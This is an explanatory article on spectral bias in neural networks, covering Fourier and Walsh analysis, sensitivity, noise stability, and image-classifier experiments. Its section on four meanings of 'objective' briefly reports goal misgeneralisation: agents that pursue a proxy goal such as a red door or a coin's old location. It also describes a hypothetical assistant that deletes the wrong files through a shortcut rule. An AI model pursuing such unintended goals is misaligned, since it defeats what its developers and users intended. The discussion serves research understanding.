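# Spectral bias: do neural networks underlearn objectives that depend on fine distinctions?

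## Training, targets and what counts as an objective

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to learn the parts of an input-output rule that vary slowly with the input before the parts that vary quickly. Sometimes they never learn the quickly varying parts. This matters in practice because much of what people want from an AI system depends on small differences between inputs, such as the one word that reverses an instruction. If networks are slow to learn such differences, they may learn the objectives that depend on them imprecisely. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "objective" means, and the word has at least four meanings in machine learning.

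### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of sorting cat and dog photographs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the network has to turn them into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. It does so in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the non-linear step, the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The weights are the network's parameters. The target function is the input-output rule that the training data reflect and that the network is meant to fit.

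Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the mean squared error. The difference between the network's output and the target value at a training input is called the residual, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals over all training inputs. Most of the theory of spectral bias is about how the residual shrinks.

Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. Hanada compares it to standing on hilly ground in complete darkness and using a ball to find the lowest point, repeatedly letting it roll a little and stopping it. The ball's position stands for the parameters and its height for the loss. Each step replaces every parameter θ with θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss and ε is the learning rate. If ε is small enough, one step lowers the loss by about ε times the squared steepness of the slope, so the loss keeps falling until the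 ground is nearly flat. The ball may stop in a local dip rather than at the lowest point. Each step usually uses a small random batch of the data. All inputs share the same parameters, so a step that corrects the output for one photograph also shifts the output for others, and this spill-over causes spectral bias.

The purpose of lowering the loss on the training data is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that the network has not seen. A low training loss does not guarantee this. Hanada gives the example of six data points lying near the curve y = x². A polynomial of degree five passes through all six exactly but departs sharply from the curve outside the region they cover. Similarly, if a network is trained to classify photographs of dogs and cats, and the training set contains a few white dogs but no white cats, it can lower its loss slightly by adopting the rule that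 white animals are dogs. It will then mislabel white cats. Even a large training set does not determine what the function does on all other inputs, so many functions can fit the same data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the network and the training procedure. Spectral bias is one of these biases. It is a special case of simplicity bias, the broader tendency of networks to settle on simple rules that fit the data.

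### Slow waves and fast waves

Researchers separate the slow and fast parts of a target by writing it as a sum of sine and cosine waves, which is possible for any reasonably well-behaved curve on an interval. Each wave, or component, has a frequency, which is the number of cycles it completes across the interval, and an amplitude, which is its height.

*Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2022) uses the curve f(x) = sin(x) + sin(5x) between −π and π as its opening illustration. Over this interval, the slow wave, sin(x), completes one cycle and the fast wave, sin(5x), completes five. Between x = 0.94 and x = 1.57, about a tenth of the interval, the curve rises by 2.19, from −0.19 to 2. The slow wave contributes only 0.19 of this, rising from 0.81 to 1, while the fast wave rises from −1 to 1. A network that had fitted only the slow wave would give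 nearly the same output for both inputs.

We can find the amplitude of the sine wave with frequency k in a curve by multiplying the curve by sin(kx), averaging the product over the interval and doubling the result. Here the amplitude is 1 for k = 1 and k = 5, and 0 for every other k, because the product of two sine waves of different frequency averages to zero.

The residual is also a curve, so it splits into waves in the same way, and the mean squared error is half the sum of their squared amplitudes. For this target, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 1, and one that fits the slow wave exactly but misses the fast wave entirely has a loss of 0.5. If the fast wave were a tenth as tall, the loss would start at 0.505, and fitting only the slow wave would reduce it to 0.005, removing 99 per cent of the error.

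A distinction can be "fine" because the output changes quickly with the input, or because getting it wrong adds little to the loss. Spectral bias concerns how quickly the output changes. The two are easy to confuse because smooth functions have small amplitudes at high frequencies, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods*. In many ordinary targets, the high-frequency components are also small, so a network that misses them may do so for either reason.

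Training shows spectral bias when the low-frequency components of the residual shrink towards zero faster than the high-frequency ones. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, analysed small ReLU networks whose inputs lie on a sphere and found that some starting conditions and some distributions of error reverse this order. Zhai concludes that the principle is "a tendency rather than a rule", at least on curved domains of that kind.

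Two groups found the effect independently in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), which first circulated in June 2018. Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the Frequency Principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), submitted on 3 July, and noted in a footnote that the other group had found a similar result "almost at the same time". Both groups wanted to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples often generalise well, even though they can fit random labels. A preference for low frequencies offered a partial explanation, because natural signals such as images and sounds have most of their power there. The follow-up paper *Frequency Principle* (2019) also concluded that the same preference leads to poor generalisation when high frequencies dominate the target.

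### Four things called an objective

The training objective is the quantity that the training procedure optimises, either a loss to minimise or, in reinforcement learning, a reward to maximise. People usually write it as a formula or a short program, in which case no network has to learn it, and its value can change sharply with small changes in the input. For example, a program can return 1 when a string of bits contains an even number of ones and 0 otherwise. It makes no errors, even though flipping any single bit changes the answer. Spectral bias can affect a network that has to produce outputs the program will reward, but not the program itself.

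No one can write a formula for how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to score answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer y a higher score than the rejected answer y′. Hanada gives the loss as −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, which is interpreted as the probability that people prefer y. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is therefore both a function that one network learns and the training objective of another. If the reward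 model has blurred a distinction, that distinction is missing from the chatbot's training signal, however well the chatbot itself learns.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a value function as the expected cumulative reward from a given state, V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and γ is 0.9. A position one step from the exit has a value of 0.9. A position just across a thin wall from it, but twenty steps from the exit by the only open route, has a value of about 0.12. Although the reward is very simple, the value function changes sharply across the wall. Networks often fit value functions too, by estimating values from experience.

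The learned objective is the goal that a trained system actually pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. By its definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose its shape, but it is not an optimiser because it does no search. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. Training has reduced their errors, but they have no internal goal of making few errors, so they have no learned objective in this strict sense.

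If a trained system has an internal objective, it need not match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its training record would look the same either way. Researchers have since seen failures of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation, the usual term for when an agent pursues a goal that earns high reward in training but not elsewhere. The coin experiment shows which goal the agent's behaviour appears to serve, which Hubinger and colleagues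 call the "behavioural objective", but it does not settle whether the agent represents a goal internally.

Of these four, networks directly fit the reward model and the value function. Each has a target and a residual, and training can remove some components of the residual sooner than others, so results about spectral bias apply with little change. They also apply to the system's behaviour, the rule that picks an output for each input, though nobody calls that an objective. A learned objective has no training data of its own, such as pairs of situations and correct goals. Whatever goal emerges is one that happened to produce behaviour that scored well.

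An argument from spectral bias to an AI's goals therefore needs an extra step, and the red door example suggests that the step is large. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in every training maze, so gradient descent has no difference between them to remove, quickly or slowly. Spectral bias could at most make one rule more likely to be learned, and it is not obvious which of the two is smoother. The orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence, is also about objectives in the sense of an AI's goals.

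### Late, never, or replaced

Two instructions to a software assistant, "Delete the files that are in the archive folder" and "Delete the files that are not in the archive folder", differ by one word but call for opposite deletions. If one in a hundred training instructions of this form contains "not", a rule that ignores the word is right 99 times out of 100. If a network underlearns the distinction, that could mean any of three things.

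The network might learn the distinction late. It would first learn the gist and treat both sentences alike, then separate them with further training. This delay is harmless if training runs long enough, but developers often stop training early on purpose, when performance on held-out data begins to worsen.

The assistant might never learn to handle "not" correctly. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that in many situations the high-frequency part of the residual is still sizeable after the loss has effectively levelled off. The assistant would then keep making mistakes with "not", even on sentences from its training data, although the overall loss had almost stopped falling.

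Training might instead put a smoother rule in its place, one that fits the training data perfectly. This happens with the two-wave curve, sin(x) + sin(5x), when it is sampled at six evenly spaced points (−2π/3, −π/3, 0, π/3, 2π/3 and π). The fast wave exactly cancels the slow one at each point, so all six training values are zero, and a network that outputs zero everywhere has no training error. It takes at least eleven evenly spaced points to rule out every slower combination of waves. Xu, Zhang and Xiao note more generally that a finite training set carries information only up to a certain frequency, and that networks tend to keep their output small beyond it. For the assistant, the equivalent would be a training set in which every "not" sentence also contained some other cue, such as the word "keep". A network could follow that cue and score perfectly in training, then delete the wrong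 files when a "not" sentence lacked it.

More training can help when a network is slow to learn a fine distinction, but not when it has learned a smooth rule in place of the intended one. Correcting that takes different data, and the problem shows up only in tests where the two rules disagree. Calling the "not" a high-frequency distinction also assumes that two sentences that differ only by it are close together as inputs, and it is not obvious what "close" means for text, as it is for points on a line.

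## What high frequency means for images, bits and text

Whether a distinction is high-frequency depends on which inputs count as close together. For images, researchers usually use the straight-line distance between their pixel values, and for strings of bits they count the positions where two strings differ. Text has no standard distance. Whichever distance is used, the high-frequency part of a function is the part that disappears when you average the outputs over nearby inputs.

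### Images

For images, "frequency" can mean two things. The frequency of an image describes how quickly the brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A plain grey square has only frequency zero, while a fine checkerboard has a high frequency. Spectral bias is about a different frequency, which describes how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. *Frequency Principle* calls the first "image frequency" and the second "response frequency".

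An image can have a high frequency while a function of that image has a low one, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a function can measure how closely an image matches a fine checkerboard by adding up the pixels where the white squares should be and subtracting the rest. The checkerboard has a high image frequency, but the function is linear, so its output changes slowly and steadily. Another function could multiply an image's average brightness by 1,000, drop the fraction and output whether the result is even. This function depends only on average brightness, not on fine detail, yet a tiny overall brightening can reverse its output. So a network's failure to pick up fine texture in photographs is not in itself evidence of spectral bias.

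A wave over images has the form sin(2πk·x), where x is the list of pixel values and k is a list of frequencies, one for each pixel. If a function has strong components with a high frequency for some pixel, a small change in that pixel can change the output a lot. *Frequency Principle* suggests that this sensitivity is a source of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

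Nobody can compute the full set of these waves for a real image classifier. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so trying just two values for each number would take 2³⁰⁷² images. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) therefore relies on two indirect measurements. In one, the researchers added a wave of known frequency to the training labels and checked how readily the network reproduced it. In the other, they blended one test image gradually into another, typically through 50 to 100 intermediate images, and computed the frequencies in the network's outputs along the way.

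The blending method showed that frequency varies across the input space. More accurate networks had smoother outputs along paths between two images of the same class, and less smooth outputs along paths between classes. A single figure for the whole function would not show this difference. However, a half-and-half blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, so the method partly measures behaviour on images that networks rarely receive.

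### Spheres and scattered data

Theorists often assume that the inputs lie on a sphere, as they do after being rescaled to the same length. Spherical harmonics are the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. On a circle, they are the ordinary waves sin(kθ) and cos(kθ), which complete k cycles in one revolution. On the surface of a ball, with coordinates x, y and z, the harmonic of degree 0 is a constant, those of degree 1 are x, y and z, and those of degree 2 include xy and x² − y². The degree corresponds to frequency. Around the equator, for example, x² − y² completes two cycles, and for every k some harmonic of degree k completes k cycles. Any reasonably well-behaved function on the sphere is a weighted sum of harmonics, so the residual splits into components as it does on a line.

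Real data seldom cover a sphere, or any other simple shape, evenly. Ordinary waves then stop being useful, as Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, because there are too many of them. In d dimensions there are roughly 2ᵈ clearly different waves even at low frequencies, but with N data points we can tell at most N waves apart. By that rough count, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would be enough for about 15 dimensions.

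Their substitute starts from a kernel, a function k(y, z) that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is exp(−s|y − z|²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel can smooth any set of outputs f on the data by replacing the value at each point y with the sum of k(y, z)f(z) over all data points z. For some patterns of outputs, called eigenfunctions of the kernel, this only multiplies the pattern by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Eigenfunctions that change slowly across the data have large eigenvalues, while those that alternate between close neighbours have small ones because smoothing nearly erases them. Listing the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest therefore orders them from low frequency to high.

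This definition works for text, provided that someone supplies the similarities between sentences, and those similarities determine which distinctions are high-frequency. Suppose there are four instructions: "delete the files that are archived", "delete the files that are not archived", and the same two with "copy" in place of "delete". Let the kernel be 1 for a sentence with itself, 0.9 for two different sentences with the same verb, and 0.1 for any other pair. The pattern that assigns +1 to "delete" and −1 to "copy" has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.7. The pattern that assigns +1 to sentences without "not" and −1 to those with it has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so "not" is a high-frequency distinction. If the kernel is instead 0.9 for two different sentences that agree about "not" and 0.1 for other pairs, the two eigenvalues swap and the verb becomes the high-frequency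 distinction.

Hong and colleagues use kernels that depend only on the data. If the kernel were derived from the network's own training, the claim that networks learn low frequencies first would be nearly true by definition.

### Strings of bits

For strings of bits, the definitions are exact and small cases can be worked by hand. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The product of any set of bits is then the parity of that set: +1 if it contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. As O'Donnell (2021) shows, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way:

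f(x) = Σ c(S) · (product of the bits in S)

Here S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the bits, including the empty set, whose product is the constant 1. This sum is the Fourier–Walsh expansion. The degree of a component is the number of bits in S. The coefficient c(S) is f multiplied by that component, averaged over all strings. Coefficients for sine waves are calculated in nearly the same way. If f outputs only +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1.

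Degree is the counterpart of frequency because a variable x that takes only the values −1 and +1 equals sin(πx/2), a wave that completes half a cycle between the two values. A product of k bits is therefore a product of k such waves, one in each bit's direction. *Frequency Principle* calculates the ordinary frequencies of the parity function and finds that they are concentrated at the highest frequencies detectable from such inputs, with no component at zero frequency.

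The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings, and it follows directly from the coefficients:

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c(S)²

where |S| is the degree. To see why, consider flipping bit i. This reverses the sign of every product that contains bit i and leaves the others alone. Half the change in the output is therefore the part of f made up of those products, and its average square is the sum of c(S)² over the sets that contain i. For a function with outputs of ±1, that average square is also the share of strings on which flipping bit i matters. Adding up over all the bits counts each set |S| times.

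Four rules on three bits illustrate this. FIRST copies the first bit, MAJORITY gives the more common bit, PARITY gives the product of all three, and AND gives 1 (written as −1) only if all three bits are 1.

| Rule | Expansion | Flips that change the output, over all 8 strings | Sum of squared coefficients times degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | x₁ | 8 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃ | 12 | 3 × (¼ × 1) + ¼ × 3 | 1.5 |
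| PARITY | x₁x₂x₃ | 24 | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| AND | ¾ + ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ¼(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + ¼x₁x₂x₃ | 6 | 3 × (1/16 × 1) + 3 × (1/16 × 2) + 1/16 × 3 | 0.75 |

Counting flips directly gives the same answers. For MAJORITY, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips do at each of the other six strings, for a total of 12 over the 8 strings. For AND, all three flips change the output at 111, and one does at each of 011, 101 and 110. MAJORITY, PARITY and AND all contain a component of degree 3, so they differ in the weight of that component rather than in their highest degree.

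The rules differ more in average sensitivity as strings get longer. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for FIRST, about 8 for MAJORITY, 101 for PARITY and almost zero for AND. In a monotone rule, changing a 0 to a 1 can push the output in only one direction. O'Donnell also proves that no monotone rule has a higher average sensitivity than MAJORITY, whose sensitivity grows only as about 0.8√n for n bits. To be as sensitive as PARITY, a rule needs bits whose effect reverses depending on the other bits.

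The word "not" has this effect. If one bit encodes whether a file is archived and another encodes whether the instruction contains "not", then whether to delete the file is the product of the two bits, a component of degree 2. Each additional negation would multiply the product by one more bit.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, extend average sensitivity to functions with numerical outputs by taking a quarter of the squared change in output for each bit flip. By this measure, the average of n bits has a sensitivity of only 1/n. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are biased toward functions of low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin describe this bias as an analogue of spectral bias and connect it to transformers' difficulty with parity.

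### One exact pattern out of 1,024

Parity and a rule that detects one exact pattern both seem to depend on fine distinctions, but their average sensitivities are very different. Suppose a rule on ten bits outputs −1 for the string 1011001110 and +1 for every other string. At that string, all ten flips change the output, just as they do for parity. Each of its ten neighbours has one flip that changes the output, and the remaining 1,013 strings have none. The average sensitivity is 20/1,024, or about 0.02, compared with 10 for parity.

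The rule's average sensitivity is low because its output hardly ever varies, not because the rule is smooth. A network that always output +1 would be right on 1,023 of the 1,024 strings. O'Donnell shows that a function that picks out a single string has coefficients of equal size on every subset of the bits. For the ten-bit rule, each of the 1,023 components other than the constant has a coefficient of plus or minus 1/512. Their squares add up to the variance of the output, which is only 0.0039. About two-thirds of this variance belongs to components of degree 4, 5 or 6, because most subsets of ten bits are about that size, and only 1 per cent belongs to degree 1. Dividing the average sensitivity by the variance gives the average degree of the varying part, which is 5 for this rule, 1 for FIRST and 10 for ten-bit parity.

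These figures assume that all strings are equally common and that the network receives ten separate bits. If the exact pattern made up half the data, a network that ignored it would be wrong on half the examples. If the input included an eleventh bit that was 1 exactly when the pattern was present, the network would only have to copy that bit, so the rule would have a lower degree and be as simple as FIRST. Common words often have both advantages. For example, "not" is an exact pattern of three letters, but the software that splits text into units for a language model usually treats it as a single unit.

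Being sensitive at some strings, being sensitive at every string and being a rare exception are therefore different properties of a rule. Parity is sensitive at every string. The exact-pattern rule is very sensitive at one string and is also a rare exception. MAJORITY on 101 bits is sensitive at some strings but is not a rare exception. When the vote is 51 to 50, any of 51 single-bit flips changes the output, but when it is 60 to 41, none does. Rarity also limits average sensitivity. If a rule on n bits outputs −1 on a share p of all strings, its average sensitivity is at most 2np, because every flip that changes the output starts or ends at one of those strings.

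So evidence that networks struggle with parity does not show that they will miss a rare exception to an instruction. They may well miss it, but more likely because it adds little to the loss or because the training data contain too few examples of it.

### Noise stability

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is a poor measure of how simple a language model's function is, and propose noise stability instead. O'Donnell explains the idea with an election. Each vote is a bit, and the count records it correctly with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. If x is the list of true votes and y the list of recorded ones, the noise stability of a voting rule f is the average of f(x)f(y). In terms of the coefficients,

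noise stability at ρ = Σ ρ^|S| · c(S)²

so each component shrinks by a factor of ρ for every bit it contains. With ρ = 0.9 and 101 voters, noise stability is 0.9 for FIRST, about 0.71 for MAJORITY and 0.00002 for PARITY. The result of a majority vote would survive the errors about 86 per cent of the time, while the result under PARITY would survive about half the time, no better than chance. Average sensitivity is the slope of noise stability at ρ = 1, which means that it describes only the response to a vanishingly small amount of noise.

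A language model converts words into lists of real numbers, which have no natural "flip". Noise stability's main improvement is that it doesn't need flips. Haris and colleagues replace x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)z, where x and z are independent draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The components become Hermite polynomials, but the formula keeps the same form, with ρ raised to the power of each component's degree.

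Noise stability can also give a tighter upper limit on how much of a function's weight (the sum of its squared coefficients) lies at high degree. For example, if a function of 256 bits has 99 per cent of its weight at degree 1 and 1 per cent at degree 256, its average sensitivity is 3.55, mostly because of the 1 per cent. Average sensitivity alone limits the weight at degree 15 or above to at most 24 per cent. Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 lowers that limit to 14 per cent. Haris and colleagues calculated both kinds of limit for four language models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma) on inputs of 256 tokens, the units into which a model's text is split, and found that the limits from noise stability were between two and nearly ten times lower.

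They also object that average sensitivity does not explain why these models rely so heavily on a few tokens. A standard theorem about average sensitivity would allow up to 1,024 tokens to each have at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, but they found only five to ten. This comparison is weak, because the influences add up to the total, so at most ten tokens could ever have a tenth each. Noise stability does not detect this reliance either, since it is exactly ρ both for x₁, which depends on one input, and for (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, which depends equally on all of them.

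### Other preferences for simple rules

Low frequency is only one measure of simplicity, and other measures can rank functions in the opposite order. Parity has a very short description ("multiply all the bits") but the highest possible average sensitivity. A gentle curve through a hundred arbitrary heights can have a low frequency throughout, but describing it takes a long list of numbers. A network biased towards low frequencies would favour the curve over parity, and a bias towards short descriptions would reverse that preference.

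Networks also tend to learn simpler statistics of their data before more complicated ones, which *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from spectral bias. In the studies it reviews, image classifiers first use the average of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, then more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions follow how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, then sequences of three words. These statistics describe the data, while frequency is a property of the function the network computes.

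A function can be smooth without relying on simple statistics, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose data points sit at the four corners of a square and opposite corners share a label. The two classes have the same average position, so a network that used only averages could not separate them, but the smooth function x₁x₂ can. A table of which words tend to follow which, by contrast, is a very simple statistic, but its prediction can change completely when a single word changes.

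Biderman and colleagues raise, as a research question, the possibility that both orders have the same cause. Networks may learn the most common patterns first, and natural data may happen to be rich in low frequencies and simple statistics. If so, a network trained on text in which "not" was common and usually decisive would learn the word early, even if it counted as a high-frequency distinction.

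## Experiments in which low frequencies are learned first

The clearest evidence for spectral bias comes from training networks to fit sums of known sine waves, because researchers can track the error in each wave separately. The components of real data are harder to separate, so the evidence there is less direct.

### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit the sum of ten sine waves on inputs between 0 and 1. The waves had frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The training set was 200 evenly spaced points, which gave the fastest wave four points per cycle. Every step used all 200 points, so the random choice of batches could not affect the order of learning. Training ran for 80,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Every 100 steps, they measured the height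 of each wave in the network's output and divided it by the wave's height in the target, so a ratio of 1 means that the wave has its full height. They averaged the results over ten runs, shifting the waves sideways by random amounts in each run.

When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the low-frequency waves to their full amplitude first. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. If the network's output starts near zero, the lowest-frequency wave accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the initial loss and the highest-frequency wave for about 26 per cent. The network still fitted the low-frequency waves first. This separates the two senses of a "fine" distinction, because if the network had first removed the errors that contributed most to the loss, it would have fitted the high-frequency waves first.

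High frequencies can take much longer to learn than low ones. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network to fit the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network had fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but took about 22,000 to fit the whole curve. That is 440 times as long, although their theory, in which training time grows with the square of the frequency, implies only a twelvefold gap between the two waves. The results differ probably because the epoch counts come from snapshots of the fit, not from the times at which each wave reached the same percentage error. The 440-fold difference is therefore not a general ratio between the learning times of fast and slow waves.

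Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily a trained network loses each wave. They trained a network on equally tall waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved its parameters a set distance in a random direction and measured the waves again, averaging over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves were much less robust. They interpret this to mean that a high-frequency wave needs many parameters to have precisely coordinated values, so only a small share of possible parameter settings produce one. If so, a random disturbance would tend to damage fine distinctions before coarse ones. The test is only weak evidence about the effects of further training, which doesn't move parameters in random directions.

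*Frequency Principle* shows the same order in a network trained to output the brightness of each pixel in a photograph from its coordinates. Early in training, the output was a blurred version of the photograph, and the detail came later. The two meanings of "frequency" coincide here because the inputs are positions in the image.

### Noisy labels and the early dip

Rahaman and colleagues used an indirect test for images with hundreds of pixels. They took two classes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and labeled one class 0 and the other 1. They then added noise equal to β sin(k‖x‖) to each training label, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, k sets the noise's frequency, and β sets its height. Finally, they measured the validation loss, which is the network's loss on separate images with clean labels.

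Low-frequency noise made the best validation loss worse. High-frequency noise had little effect on it, even when strong, but the loss reached its best value early in training and then rose.

Spectral bias explains the dip. The network first learns the slowly varying part of its training labels. If the noise is high-frequency, that part is almost the same as the clean labels, so for a while the network's output is close to them. The network then learns the noise too, which adds error because the validation labels are clean. If the noise is low-frequency, the network learns it together with the digits, so there is no stage when it has learned only the digits.

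To check this explanation, Rahaman and colleagues used a kernel to sort patterns of outputs on the MNIST images from smooth to rapidly alternating. They then added noise to the labels, with stronger noise for the more rapidly alternating patterns. The network's output matched the clean labels around the 200th training step, when the validation loss was lowest. It then gradually learned the rapidly alternating patterns, and the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling.

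Basri and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with a more familiar kind of noise, when they randomly changed half the labels in MNIST. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images first improved greatly, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Because random errors don't depend on what an image looks like, very similar images often get different labels, so much of this noise is high-frequency.

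The high-frequency part of the labels in these experiments was deliberately added noise, so learning it late was useful. If there had been a high-frequency distinction that mattered, the network would also have missed it at the bottom of the dip. Developers who stop training when the validation loss stops improving would avoid this problem only if their validation data tested the distinction often enough to affect the loss.

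### Measuring the order without adding noise

*Frequency Principle* objects that adding noise contaminates the labels, and that Rahaman and colleagues tested only a six-layer network with squared error. The paper describes two ways to measure the order in which a network learns frequencies using the original labels.

The first is the projection method. The researchers choose one direction in the space of images, usually the one along which the training images vary most. Each image's position along this direction is a single number, so they can split the labels into waves along it, as they would for a curve. During training they track the error at several frequencies, each as a share of that component's size in the labels. They tested a network with tanh units (which use a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU) on MNIST and a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters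 across the whole image) on CIFAR-10. Both networks learned low frequencies first, and other directions gave similar results.

We learn little about a function of 3,072 numbers from one direction, so the second method, filtering, covers all directions at once. It averages the labels over nearby images to get the low-frequency part, then subtracts that average from the original labels to get the high-frequency part. The researchers split the network's outputs in the same way and compare each part with the corresponding part of the labels. Suppose an image is labelled 1 but most of its neighbours are labelled 0, so the average is 0.2. The low-frequency part is 0.2 and the high-frequency part is 0.8. A network that outputs 0.2 for this image and everything near it has fitted the low-frequency part exactly and has learned none of the high-frequency part.

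The result could depend on how wide a neighbourhood the average covers, so the researchers tried a large range of widths. They tested a tanh network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and the much larger image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The low-frequency error fell faster than the high-frequency error in every case they examined.

They also predicted that the distance between the network's outputs and the averaged labels would shrink at first and then grow as the network began to learn the high-frequency part. They expected the turning point to come earlier when the averaging is wider, because that leaves less for the network to learn first. Both predictions held, including for VGG16.

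Neither method fully separates the effect of frequency from the effect of size. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the low-frequency components of the labels are also by far the largest. Dividing each error by the size of its component makes the errors comparable, but size might still affect how quickly a network learns a component. The experiment with rising wave heights rules out size as the explanation for sine waves on a line. For photographs, the better evidence comes from experiments that add waves of equal height and different frequencies to the labels.

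### Smooth within classes, sharp between them

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, where each label is a list of ten probabilities, with 1 for the correct class. They took some of the probability from the correct class and shared it out evenly, varying the amount as a wave in ‖x‖. Networks learned waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn waves of high enough frequency within the 250 epochs of training. At one intermediate frequency, the network began to fit the wave at about epoch 150. Wider networks of the same design learned a given frequency more readily.

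Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also trained networks on waves that depended on how strongly an image matched a particular striped pattern. The networks learned these more readily when the stripes were broad than when they were narrow, which links frequency within the image to the frequency of the function being learned. One possible reason is that natural photographs differ from each other mostly in their broad patterns, so the training images cover those directions more densely. Another is the networks' convolutional design. They do not determine the cause.

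Their other method blends one test image into another and does not alter the labels. For CIFAR-10, they used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. Along each path from one image to the other, they calculated the share of the variation in the network's output that was above a fixed frequency. During training, this share rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class.

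The gap between the two kinds of path also widened with almost everything that made the networks more accurate:

- better network designs
- more training images
- training on altered copies of the images
- training a second network on the outputs of a first

The exception was mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Mild blending tended to widen the gap and raise accuracy, but strong blending did the opposite.

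A more accurate classifier can have a higher frequency overall and still be smoother near the examples of each class. Its output should stay nearly constant among pictures of cats and change abruptly between cats and dogs. Building that abrupt step out of sine waves takes higher frequencies than building a gradual slope from cat to dog, but the step is flatter than the slope around any one picture of a cat.

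The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the models Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested, frequency between classes rose during training. Frequency within classes fell in some models, such as the ResNet family, and rose more slowly than between classes in others, such as the CoAtNet family. They suggest that this is because ImageNet classes are more varied. In ResNet50, the output changed more rapidly within varied classes than within uniform ones.

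These results qualify the claim that real classifiers learn low frequencies first. The learned function does gain high frequencies during training, but mainly at the boundaries between classes, where fitting the labels requires them. Elsewhere it can become smoother.

### How general the order is

Researchers have found the same order in many set-ups. *Frequency Principle* reports it for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and for training on either all the data at once or random batches. Xu and colleagues add that the learning rate is not important for reproducing it, and that one group also found it in training without gradients. Basri and colleagues observed it in networks with five and ten hidden layers, as well as in the shallow networks their theory covers.

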